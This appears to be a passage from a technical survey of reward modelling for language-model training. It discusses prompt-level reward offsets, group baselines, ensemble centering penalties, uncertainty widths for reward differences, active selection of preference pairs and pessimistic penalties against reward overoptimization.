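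*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) compares two ways of reducing this noise. Subtracting a moving average of all rewards so far removes a constant shared by every prompt, but not the variation in offsets between prompts. The RLOO baseline removes both, and was much more effective in the paper's comparison. PPO instead trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the average reward from the prompt, so the critic has to learn each prompt's offset.

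The noise may be tolerable when batches are large. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 20,000 prompts with a Bradley-Terry reward model. On a benchmark of difficult chat requests, the one-response method scored 46.7, GRPO 46.8, ReMax 45.1 and RLOO 44.6. Leaving the offset in the advantages didn't noticeably lower the score, although the scores don't measure how much this reward model's offsets varied between prompts.

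Hu and colleagues also object that group baselines reward a response for beating its group instead of for being "globally good". This objection makes sense for rule-based rewards, where a reward of 1 means a correct answer regardless of the prompt. A Bradley-Terry reward has no such common scale across prompts, so it can only measure how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt.

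Their concern about dividing by the group's standard deviation is better founded, though they overstate it by warning that advantages explode when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. In a group of four, no advantage can exceed about 1.7. But rewards of 5, 5, 5 and 5.01 give the last response the same advantage as rewards of 5, 5, 5 and 10. GRPO can therefore make as large an update from a tiny, uncertain gap as from a large one, so it matters how uncertain the gap is.

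### Ranking across prompts and fixed cutoffs

Developers sometimes score a large collection of responses and fine-tune a model on the best 10%. Suppose that response quality within each prompt has a standard deviation of 1, the prompts' offsets have a standard deviation of 3, and both follow normal distributions. The top 10% by raw reward are then, on average, only 0.55 above their prompts' mean quality, because the cutoff mostly selects prompts with high offsets. Keeping the best of ten responses to each prompt raises that average to 1.54. Ahmadian and colleagues test RAFT, which likewise fine-tunes the policy on the best-ranked of several responses to each prompt.

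Some of the variation in reward between prompts could be real, because models answer some questions better than others. Comparisons within a prompt can't separate this variation from arbitrary offsets. Each prompt in a preference dataset is like a separate contest between models, with its own zero. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits Bradley-Terry ratings separately for each contest, sets one rating in each to zero, and warns against subtracting ratings from different contests.

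A fixed cutoff has the same weakness. A system that shows users only responses with a positive reward would show a pair scored 5 and 3 but hide a pair scored −95 and −97, although both pairs of scores express the same preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer that turns rewards into probabilities for uses such as safety checks. A layer that takes only the reward as input can't correct for offsets that vary between prompts, because it gives equal rewards equal probabilities. To correct for them, it would also need the prompt as input and training labels for the quality of individual responses.

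*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses labels of this kind. Its model gives each response a normal distribution of quality with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, where $s$ represents disagreement between people, not a lack of data. Comparisons alone cannot determine the level or the scale, so the method adds two labels per response, one recording whether its quality is above a low threshold and the other whether it is above a high one. If 84% of judgements put a response above a threshold of 0 and 50% put it above a threshold of 1, both $r$ and $s$ must be about 1.

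They prove that two such thresholds are enough to determine $r$ and $s$ for every response covered by the labels. In the experiments, though, the labels came from LLM judges or from another reward model's scores. If that other model was trained only on same-prompt comparisons, its scores also contain arbitrary offsets, which the new model learns through the thresholds.

The offset can also affect policy training when a policy influences its own later prompts. Suppose a developer scores every turn of a conversation and adds up the scores. A first answer that steers the user towards a topic whose offset is 3 higher adds 3 to the total, even if people would prefer a different answer. Comparing whole conversations that begin with the same prompt avoids this, because only the opening prompt's offset remains undetermined. Offsets also matter when a developer combines two reward models by taking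 the lower of their scores, because they affect which model's score is used.

### Ensembles and the centering penalty

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pointed out that offsets make some ways of combining an ensemble's rewards "meaningless". For example, three reward models might score responses A and B as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12 | 11 |
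| Model 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Model 3 | −9 | −8 |
| Lowest score | −9 | −8 |
| Average score | 1.67 | 1.33 |

Two of the three models score A above B, but taking the lowest score selects B, because the third model's offset is so low that it gives both responses their lowest score. Subtracting 30 from both of the first model's scores changes none of its predictions, but taking the lowest score then selects A. The average selects A either way. The standard deviation of A's scores is about 10, even though the models' estimates of the gap between A and B differ by at most 2.

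Eisenstein and colleagues' remedy is the *centering penalty* that *RewardUQ*'s ensemble later adopted. It adds

$$\eta\,\big[r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big]^2$$

to the training loss for each pair, with a small positive $\eta$. (The paper prints it with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would push the sum away from zero, so this is presumably a slip.) A model that can represent any offset satisfies the penalty without changing its predicted gaps. If the gap is 2, the rewards become 1 and −1. The penalty therefore makes the average of the two compared responses the reference for each prompt.

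The later paper *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) keeps the penalty in a system that chooses which responses a judge should compare. One of its methods draws a random score for each response from that response's uncertainty interval, then picks the responses with the highest and lowest scores. If shared offsets widened every interval to 10 either side while the real gaps between responses were about 1, this choice would be almost random. *RewardUQ* calls centering a crucial step that developers often overlook.

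Centering makes the ensemble's offsets agree but doesn't make them correct. Two excellent answers to one prompt get an average reward of zero, as do two poor answers to another, so centered rewards don't measure quality across prompts. The penalty also applies only to the training pairs, so the models may still disagree about the offset of a new prompt.

The centering penalty can also remove variance that the ensemble should keep, when the model can't change the offset separately from the gaps. In the earlier example with embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the comparisons determine only the second weight of the reward head. Suppose this weight is 1 in every ensemble member. The sum of the two rewards is twice the first weight plus the second, so the centering penalty drives the first weight to −0.5 in every member if training runs long enough. Every member then scores the new response $(3,0)$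 exactly 1 below $(1,0)$. The ensemble's variance for this difference is zero, but it should be large because no comparison supports the difference.

The curvature of the loss shows the same effect. Let $s$ be the sum of the two embeddings in a pair. For evenly matched responses, each pair contributes

$$\tfrac14\,dd^\top + 2\eta\,ss^\top.$$

With $\eta = 1/8$, this is exactly half of what the pair adds to the single-response matrix. AdvPO's matrix would therefore describe how tightly this loss constrains the head, but the part along $s$ comes from the convention that rewards average zero, not from people's preferences.

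Melikidze and colleagues partly counteract the loss of variance with another penalty, which keeps each ensemble member near its random starting weights. They weaken this penalty during training, so it counteracts less of the loss over time. It seems safer to leave the training loss unchanged and measure the variance of reward gaps instead.

How much of an ordinary ensemble's disagreement comes from offsets has to be measured. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward heads on a shared 2-billion-parameter model with about 50,000 preference pairs. On the four categories of RewardBench, the variance of a single response's reward across the heads had a median above 3.8. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards also varied substantially across the heads, so offsets can't be the only cause of the disagreement. Comparing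 the two variances could give a more precise answer. If the two rewards have equal variance *V* and their gap has variance *G*, the correlation between their errors is 1 − *G*/(2*V*). A correlation near 1 would mean that the two responses share almost all of the single-response variance.

Removing the offsets doesn't help with mistakes that every model makes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy converges to the one that is best for the models' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

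Banerjee and colleagues also use the variance in policy training, but one of their formulas unintentionally depends on the offset. They maximize the estimated reward $\hat r$ while limiting the average of $\sigma^2\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each response's reward. Their Theorem 2.7 gives the optimal policy as proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{\hat r/(\beta\sigma^2)}$. Suppose two responses are equally likely under $\pi_0$ and have rewards of 2 and 1 and variances of 4 and 1, with $\beta = 1$. The formula gives the first response a probability of 38%. Adding 10 to both rewards lowers this to 0.03%, and subtracting 10 raises it to 99.9%.

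That can't be the solution, because an offset adds a constant to their objective and doesn't change the limit. The proof divides by $\sigma^2$ inside an average over responses, which changes the problem when $\sigma^2$ varies between them. The correct solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\mu(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\Big),$$

where $\mu(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An offset raises $\mu(x)$ by the same amount as the rewards and cancels. The first response gets 33% in all three cases. The training algorithm works with the original objective, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

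### Shared uncertainty weakens a penalty

Even when the offset has no effect on the reward, uncertainty about it can weaken a pessimistic penalty. Suppose the error in a response's reward is the sum of two independent parts. One has standard deviation $S$ and is shared by all responses to the prompt, and the other has standard deviation $a$ and is specific to the response. The total uncertainty is

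$$\sqrt{S^2 + a^2} \approx S + \frac{a^2}{2S} \quad\text{when } a \text{ is much smaller than } S.$$

If $S = 1$ and two responses have specific parts of 0.01 and 0.1, their uncertainties are 1.00005 and 1.00499, so the penalties differ by only 0.005. If the penalty instead uses the uncertainty in the difference between each response's reward and the well-known reward of a reference, the shared part cancels and the penalties are 0.01 and 0.1, a gap of 0.09.

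The choice of which uncertainty to subtract can change which response scores higher. Suppose the better-supported response has a fitted reward of 1.00 and the other has 1.05. Subtracting the total uncertainties leaves about 0 and 0.045, so the less-supported response scores higher. Subtracting the uncertainties of the differences leaves 0.99 and 0.95, so the better-supported response scores higher.

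GRPO subtracts the group's average afterwards, which removes the shared penalty of about 1 but can't restore the lost contrast. A larger multiplier restores it only for this pair. Multiplying the penalties by 18 brings the contrast back to 0.09, but the contrast then grows with the square of $a$. A third response with a specific part of 0.2 would be penalized 0.36 more than the first, compared with 0.19 more under the difference-based penalty. The right multiplier would also depend on $S$, which varies from prompt to prompt.

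Penalizing the variance instead of the standard deviation avoids the compression, because $S^2$ then adds the same amount to every response's penalty. The pessimistic reward that Hahami and colleagues derive for a Gaussian penalizes the variance in this way. This approach works only if the shared and specific errors are independent. If their correlation is −0.5, the total uncertainties in the example become 0.995 and 0.954, so the response with the larger specific uncertainty gets the smaller penalty. Scoring differences removes the shared error regardless of the correlation.

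Comparing the policy with a reference policy doesn't remove shared errors from the estimated variance if the formula treats errors as independent, as Banerjee and colleagues' formula does. Suppose two responses share an offset error of variance $v$ and have no other errors. Moving from writing each response half the time to always writing the first carries no risk, because the offset cancels, but their formula assigns the move a variance of $v/2$.

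### Choosing a reference

The choice of reference determines which responses receive a small penalty. In a constructed example, each embedding has coordinates for the prompt's topic, the response's language (0 for English, 1 for French) and the response's level of detail. The comparisons leave the effects of topic and language on reward undetermined, with an uncertainty width of 1 per unit, but determine the effect of detail well, with a width of 0.01 per unit. For an English prompt on an unusual topic, with a topic coordinate of 3, the policy writes detailed answers in English, $(3,0,1)$, and in French, $(3,1,1)$.

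| Reference | English answer | French answer |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed vector from a common topic, (0, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 3.16 |
| The starting model's brief English answer, (3, 0, 0) | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Mean of a group with three English answers and one French | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Mean of a group with one English answer and three French | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm uses a fixed vector, ideally the most common embedding in the data. Subtracting it here leaves the topic in the difference, so both answers get large penalties that differ by only 0.16. Penalizing each response separately then favors responses that resemble the fixed vector. If the most common embedding belonged to a standard refusal, refusing would get almost no penalty on any prompt. This matters less in their algorithm because it penalizes the policy's average embedding over all prompts. Only the average of the reference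 embeddings affects that penalty, so a fixed vector equal to that average gives the same penalty as a separate reference response for each prompt.

Comparing each response with a reference response to the same prompt removes the uncertainty that comes from the topic. The penalty is then zero for copying the reference, small for changes that people have compared, such as adding detail, and large for switching to French. If the reference is a bad answer, the penalty for copying it is still zero, and only the fitted reward can move the policy away from it.

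The reference also has to resemble the policy's responses. Suppose the references are human-written and every policy response has a machine-like style that no annotator compared with human writing. All of the policy's responses then share a large uncertainty relative to the reference, which again compresses the differences between their penalties. A single sampled reference also adds its own uncertainty. If that is 0.05 in the earlier calculation, the two penalties are about 0.05 and 0.11, so the contrast falls from 0.09 to 0.06. Averaging several responses from the starting model reduces this effect.

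Comparing each response with its group's mean takes no extra sampling and matches how RLOO and GRPO compute advantages. The width of a response's difference from the mean is exactly the uncertainty of its unscaled GRPO advantage. But subtracting that width as a penalty favors responses that resemble the majority of their group. If four answers differ only in language and three are in French, the English one gets three times the penalty of each French one. If all four are in French, the penalty is zero. In a group of two, both responses are equally far from the mean, so their penalties are equal and cancel when training subtracts the group's average.

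This is especially risky without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nathan Lambert (2025), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many adaptations of RLHF code for training reasoning models turn that penalty off. Training could still use the group-mean width to shrink uncertain advantages towards zero. This would make updates more cautious without favoring the majority, but it wouldn't stop the whole group from drifting.

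The baseline for the advantage and the reference for the penalty don't have to be the same. A developer can subtract the group mean from the rewards to reduce noise, while measuring each response's uncertainty against the average embedding of the starting model's answers to the same prompt. If the group drifts into French, each French answer keeps its penalty of about 1, however many there are. But the penalty has to be added to each reward before training subtracts the group mean, so it still cancels once every answer is in French. Stopping the drift then requires either a penalty that training applies outside the group baseline or at least one sampled response still in English.

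## What the experiments on uncertainty estimates show

The most direct test of the two measures would be to train the same policy twice against the same reward model, once with single-response widths as the penalty and once with difference widths, and track true quality in both runs. No published study seems to have done this. Most experiments test whether an uncertainty estimate helps developers choose which pairs people should label.

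An estimate's success at choosing which pairs to label is weak evidence that it will work as a penalty, because mistakes have different consequences in the two uses. If the estimate wrongly rates a pair as uncertain, the developer wastes one label. If it wrongly rates a response as certain during policy training, an inflated reward goes unpenalized, and training makes similar responses more common.

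### Eight rules for choosing pairs

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight rules for choosing pairs, using the same embeddings, reward network, label source and number of labels for each. The experiments covered the harmless and helpful parts of Anthropic HH, with three open models from 2024 (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B). An existing gold reward model supplied the labels.

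Each round starts with 500 prompts and ten responses to each, which gives 22,500 possible same-prompt pairs. The rule picks between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labelling from 20,000 of these. The researchers then retrain the reward model, a small network with three hidden layers on top of the fixed embeddings.

| Rule | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| D-optimal | A batch that gives the weighted difference matrix a large determinant |
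| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, counting the pairs that already have labels |
| Unweighted determinant | The same as D-optimal, without the weights $p(1-p)$ |
| Entropy | Predicted preferences closest to 50% |
| Maximum difference | The largest predicted reward gaps |
| Coreset | A small set that gives nearly the same model as the full data |
| BatchBALD | Labels that carry the most information about a Bayesian network's weights |
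| Random | Nothing |

The determinant measures how tightly the data constrain the reward head as a whole: the larger it is, the smaller the volume of plausible heads. Its link to the uncertainty width is simple. Adding one pair with difference vector $d$ multiplies the determinant of the weighted matrix $A$ by

$$1 + p(1-p)\,d^\top A^{-1} d,$$

which is 1 plus the weighted square of the pair's width. An evenly matched pair with a width of 10 multiplies the determinant by 26. If the predicted gap is 3, the same width multiplies it by only 5.5. An evenly matched pair with a width of 0.1 hardly changes it.

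The two D-optimal rules did best on both datasets and with all three models, judged by how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to a test prompt and by the gold reward of its top choice. Most of the other rules also gave results that varied more from one training run to the next. The paper presents these results as learning curves without a table of scores, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

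D-optimal design and the unweighted determinant differ only in the factor $p(1-p)$, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of that factor, and the result favors including it. The experiment doesn't include a rule based on single-response coverage. Such a rule would have the same flaw as in the earlier example of an option that duels itself. Adding two identical responses, each with a single-response width of 10, would multiply the determinant of the single-response matrix by 201.

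Finding the best batch exactly would mean searching an enormous number of combinations, so Shen and colleagues approximate it. They start with all the candidates in the matrix and calculate how fast the determinant falls as each pair's weight shrinks. That rate is proportional to $p(1-p)\,d^\top A^{-1}d$, so the approximation ranks pairs by their weighted widths. It gives two copies of the same pair equal scores, even though the second adds less information once the first is labeled. This may partly explain why the D-optimal rules did better with small batches and frequent retraining.

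The researchers also let the rules pair responses to different prompts. In most cases this improved every rule's results for the same number of labels, which supports their earlier argument for such pairs. The tests ranked responses within each prompt, so the gain didn't come merely from learning the prompts' offsets. Entropy sampling gained the most, plausibly because responses to the same prompt that have nearly equal rewards are often near-copies, whereas responses to different prompts can have equal rewards and still differ in many ways.

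The gold model scores every response on one scale, so these results don't show whether people could make such comparisons reliably. Shen and colleagues concede that rewards could also change so sharply from prompt to prompt that learning about one prompt would help little with another.

### When a wide interval doesn't need a label

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that pairs should not be chosen for labeling by the width of their confidence intervals alone, even when the widths are computed from difference vectors. Suppose one pair has an estimated reward gap of 3 with a margin of error of 2, and another has a gap of 0.2 with a margin of 0.5. A rule based only on width would select the first pair, although its interval, from 1 to 5, already shows which response is better. The second pair's interval, from -0.3 to 0.7, includes zero, so a label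 there could settle which response is better.

Their criterion divides each width by the size of the true gap. The ideal set of labels minimizes the largest value of

$$\frac{\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}}{|w^{*\top} d|}$$

over all pairs, where $H$ is the weighted difference matrix and $w^*$ is the true head. With the margins above standing in for the widths, the ratio is 0.67 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. The true head is unknown in practice, so their algorithms have to approximate this ideal as labels come in. They report more accurate reward models and better best-of-$n$ selection than existing rules, on both real and synthetic preferences.

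For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the confidence interval Zhao and Jun use is strictly valid only with over 7 billion comparisons, so the margins are better understood as a way to rank pairs. Zhao and Jun note that other intervals would work in their framework.

*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) also collects more comparisons for pairs in which each response has a nearly 50% chance of winning, because the labels for those pairs vary the most.

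To choose the better of two responses, it is enough to know which one has the higher reward. Training a policy with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also requires the size of the gap between their rewards, because the optimal probabilities depend on it. If the interval for that gap runs from 1 to 5, the ranking is clear but the best policy is still quite uncertain.

### RewardUQ and separate intervals

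*RewardUQ* compares four methods of estimating uncertainty. It tests the estimates without using them to choose labels or train a policy, to avoid the noise that full training runs add.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Spread of rewards across 20 small networks | Only the heads |
| Ensemble of adapters | Spread across 8 sets of small changes to the base model | Adapters throughout the model |
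| Dropout | Spread when random parts of a DPO-trained model are off | The DPO policy |
| Bayesian linear head | Width under the difference matrix | One linear head |

The training data were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). The base models were general Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen 3 models further trained on 26 million preference pairs. The researchers ran the adapter and dropout methods only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required. All the final tests used RewardBench.

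The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the base model unchanged did much better when the base model was already a reward model, and fell behind the other two when it was a general model. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

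Those rankings depend on a score that mixes accuracy with uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. With $a$ for accuracy, $C_T$ for the share of all pairs that are confident and correct, and $C_F$ for the share that are confident and wrong, the score is

$$\frac{C_T}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-a) + 0.2a}.$$

You can't tell from the score alone how much of a method's lead comes from better uncertainty estimates, because the score also rewards accuracy. If a model is 80% accurate and reports no uncertainty, every prediction counts as confident and it scores 0.40. A 90% accurate model with no uncertainty would score 0.62. Now suppose the 80% accurate model has intervals that mark half of its correct predictions as confident but only a tenth of its mistakes. That information is useful, but it raises the score only to 0.42. The researchers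 do screen out badly calibrated settings when they tune each method, and the Skywork-based models made more predictions that were both confident and correct, as well as being more accurate overall.

The Bayesian linear head bears most directly on what to measure. It builds its matrix from difference vectors but uses each response's own embedding as the query, one of the four combinations compared earlier. Call the two embeddings $z_1$ and $z_2$ and their widths $u_1$ and $u_2$. The squared width of the gap between the rewards is

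$$(z_1-z_2)^\top A^{-1}(z_1-z_2) = u_1^2 + u_2^2 - 2z_1^\top A^{-1}z_2.$$

The last term accounts for the uncertainty the two responses share. *RewardUQ* combines a separate interval for each response, which leaves this term out and makes its margin for the gap a multiple of $u_1 + u_2$.

Suppose every response in two pairs has a width of 1. In the first pair, the two errors have a correlation of 0.98, so the gap has a width of 0.2. In the second, the errors are uncorrelated, so the gap has a width of 1.41. The sum $u_1+u_2$ is 2 for both pairs. With the multiplier of 0.5 that the researchers used for this method, the margins should be 0.1 and 0.71, but both come out as 1. If the predicted gap is 0.5 in each pair, only the first prediction should count as confident, but the method counts neither. Changing the multiplier wouldn't fix this, because both pairs would still get the same margin.

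The study's calibration test for these bounds wouldn't detect the problem, because it penalizes bounds only when the observed frequency of preferences falls outside them. Infinitely wide intervals would get a perfect score.

The method also leaves out the weights $p(1-p)$, which makes its widths at most half the correct size along well-covered directions. The printed formulas treat $\lambda$ inconsistently, because the training loss is an average over pairs while the matrix is a sum. With 62,000 pairs and $\lambda = 0.01$, the matrix formula gives a unit vector along an undetermined direction a width of 10, but the penalty in the training loss implies a width of about 0.04. If the code follows the formulas, the responses in a pair could share much artificial uncertainty, and dropping the last term would matter even more.

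*RewardUQ* doesn't report comparing the measures, which would be easy. A researcher could keep the trained head and the matrix, replace $u_1+u_2$ with the width of the difference vector, and rerun the same tests with no new training.

### From chosen pairs to finished models

Melikidze and colleagues test how the choice of which responses to label affects the trained models. For each prompt, their ActiveUltraFeedback system has a pool of responses from 30 open models. A rule picks two of them, and an AI judge rates each on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions. The system labels the response with the higher average rating as chosen. The researchers then train a reward model and a DPO policy on the resulting pairs, both from the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, and vary only the selection rule.

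The table shows gains over the starting model with prompts from UltraFeedback. The policy column averages the gains on four benchmarks covering maths, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The reward model column shows gains on RewardBench 2. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

| Rule | The pair it picks | Policy | Reward model |
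|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the widest interval for the preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The top responses in two random draws of the rewards | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst case, and its toughest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | The highest and lowest responses in random draws | +0.127 | +0.312 |
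| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst after the judge rates all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Always Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, and all three gave worse policies than random choice. The versions tested don't use difference widths, so these results don't test the theory behind difference vectors. All three start from a separate reward distribution for each response, and InfoMax and MaxMinLCB combine two intervals in the same way as *RewardUQ*. InfoMax would therefore rank the two pairs in the earlier example equally if their predicted gaps were equal, although one gap is seven times as uncertain as the other. The centering penalty in the ensemble's training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

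Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB try to find the best response, so they often compare two strong answers. Melikidze and colleagues argue that training benefits more from a clear contrast between a good answer and a weak one. The DeltaQwen results support this argument, because that rule produced the best policy without using an uncertainty estimate, though it also produced the worst reward model.

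Much of the success of DRTS and DeltaUCB may therefore come from finding large gaps. MaxMin finds them by having the judge rate every response, and its results are only slightly worse than the better of the two in each column. The main benefit of the uncertainty estimates seems to be that they reduce the number of ratings needed, since DRTS and DeltaUCB need ratings for two responses per prompt instead of 30. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, these two methods gave better policies than random choice did with 60,000. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection.

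The preference for large gaps seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' results, where maximum difference did worse than D-optimal design, but the candidates are quite different. Ten responses from one model may include few very poor ones, while 30 models of very different sizes produce many. The training method also matters. Random choice did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, than with DPO, but only on large datasets.

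Selection may also help less when the candidates are already good. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a two-stage rule in online DPO, where the current policy writes the candidates. The rule finds cases where the policy is uncertain, then filters them by reward gap. Random choice with the same number of labels was a strong competitor. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out more generally that most methods for designing preference datasets aim to learn preferences or a reward model, while developers ultimately want a good policy.

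### Reward learning for simulated robots

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, September 2026) varies the uncertainty method while holding the selection rule fixed. It uses 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run or navigate a maze. The learner asks 60 questions about which of two short clips of movement is better, and a simulated annotator answers using the true rewards plus noise.

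The PreferenceEKF paper compared its method with an ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation, and random sampling of the last layer's weights. PreferenceEKF restricts the network's weights to a 200-dimensional space and updates a Gaussian distribution over that space after every answer. The other methods retrain or refit on all the answers so far.

All five methods choose questions by *information gain*, which measures how much an answer is expected to reveal about the reward network. The learner samples several plausible networks and uses each to predict the chance that the first clip wins. The gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If one network predicts 90% and another 10%, the gain is 0.53 bits. If both predict 50%, the gain is zero, because the predictions are the same. An entropy rule gives both cases the same score because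 the average prediction is 50% in each.

Information gain measures uncertainty about the pair as a whole. It is unaffected by offsets and doesn't need a difference matrix. The tests compared three rules for selecting questions, which were information gain, entropy, and disagreement between the sampled networks. Only information gain did at least as well as choosing questions at random with every uncertainty method. Merker and colleagues' robot also used information gain to choose its questions.

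PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than the other methods, and trained about five times as fast as the ensemble. But when Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train policies, all the methods that actively selected questions gave similar results. The experiment is a weak test for overoptimization, because the policies learned from a fixed set of recorded movements, using an algorithm that discourages unfamiliar actions, and so had little chance to exploit errors in the reward.

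### Penalties during selection and training

AdvPO's uncertainty widths rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward, and Xu and colleagues' pair encoder identified comparisons that a stronger judge could correct. Neither experiment included uncertainty widths for the difference in reward between two responses. Other work on penalties relies on assumptions that may make single-response scores look safer than they are.

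*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a novelty score from each response's reward before picking the best of $N$. The score is the distance between two networks' outputs on that response, which should be small for familiar responses. In a simplified linear setting, the paper proves that this can raise the true reward of the chosen response by an amount that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on some subspace and that the fitted reward head errs only outside it.

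If that subspace contains all the familiar responses, same-prompt comparisons don't guarantee that the first assumption holds. In the earlier example with embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the two responses span the whole plane, so a novelty score could treat everything in it as familiar, even though the comparisons determine only the second weight of the head.

Miao and colleagues make a similar assumption when they justify using the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty. Let $\Delta$ be the error in the reward head and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the starting model's latent vectors. If $\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta \le B$, the error in the reward of a latent vector $h$ is at most

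$$\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}.$$

They then subtract a reference vector from $h$ to get the distance they use. The starting condition limits how much the reward's error varies across the starting model's responses. Part of that variation is between prompts. Comparisons of responses to the same prompt provide no direct evidence about this part, although the information bottleneck may remove much of it.

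The closest thing to a direct comparison is Ono and colleagues' test of SignCert-PO against AdvPO. SignCert-PO calculates how far the reward head would have to move before a response's advantage changed sign. With $\phi_j$ for the response's embedding, $\bar\phi$ for its group's average and $A_j$ for its advantage, that distance is

$$\frac{|A_j|}{\|\phi_j - \bar\phi\|}.$$

This is nearly the reciprocal of Zhao and Jun's ratio. The denominator is the uncertainty width of a difference between responses to the same prompt, with the identity matrix in place of a matrix built from data. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 minus $\epsilon$ over this distance, where $\epsilon$ is the assumed error in the head.

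Suppose two responses both score 0.5 above their group's average, and their embeddings are 1 and 4 away from the group's average embedding. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.2, so the second response has little effect on training. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, they are 0.6 and −0.6. The method doesn't cut negative values off at zero, so training would make the second response less likely even though the reward model scores it above average.

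SignCert-PO beat AdvPO in all six settings reported earlier, by 1 to 13 percentage points. The reward models and tasks were the same, but the methods differ in several ways. SignCert-PO uses no preference data, compares each response with its group, and considers a separate worst-case head for each response. The result suggests that a penalty based on differences can work well even without knowing which responses people compared, but it doesn't show whether a difference matrix would have improved AdvPO.

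A clean test would keep AdvPO's reward model, prompts and training method, and change only the matrix. A second pair of runs could change only the query vector. The multiplier would need to be tuned separately for each version, because the two matrices produce widths on different scales and a shared multiplier would make one version more cautious. Hahami and colleagues' formula, which sets the multiplier from the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, would make this tuning unnecessary if the widths were accurate standard deviations. Measuring gold reward throughout training, not just at the end, would show whether either version delays overoptimization or only makes the policy change more slowly.
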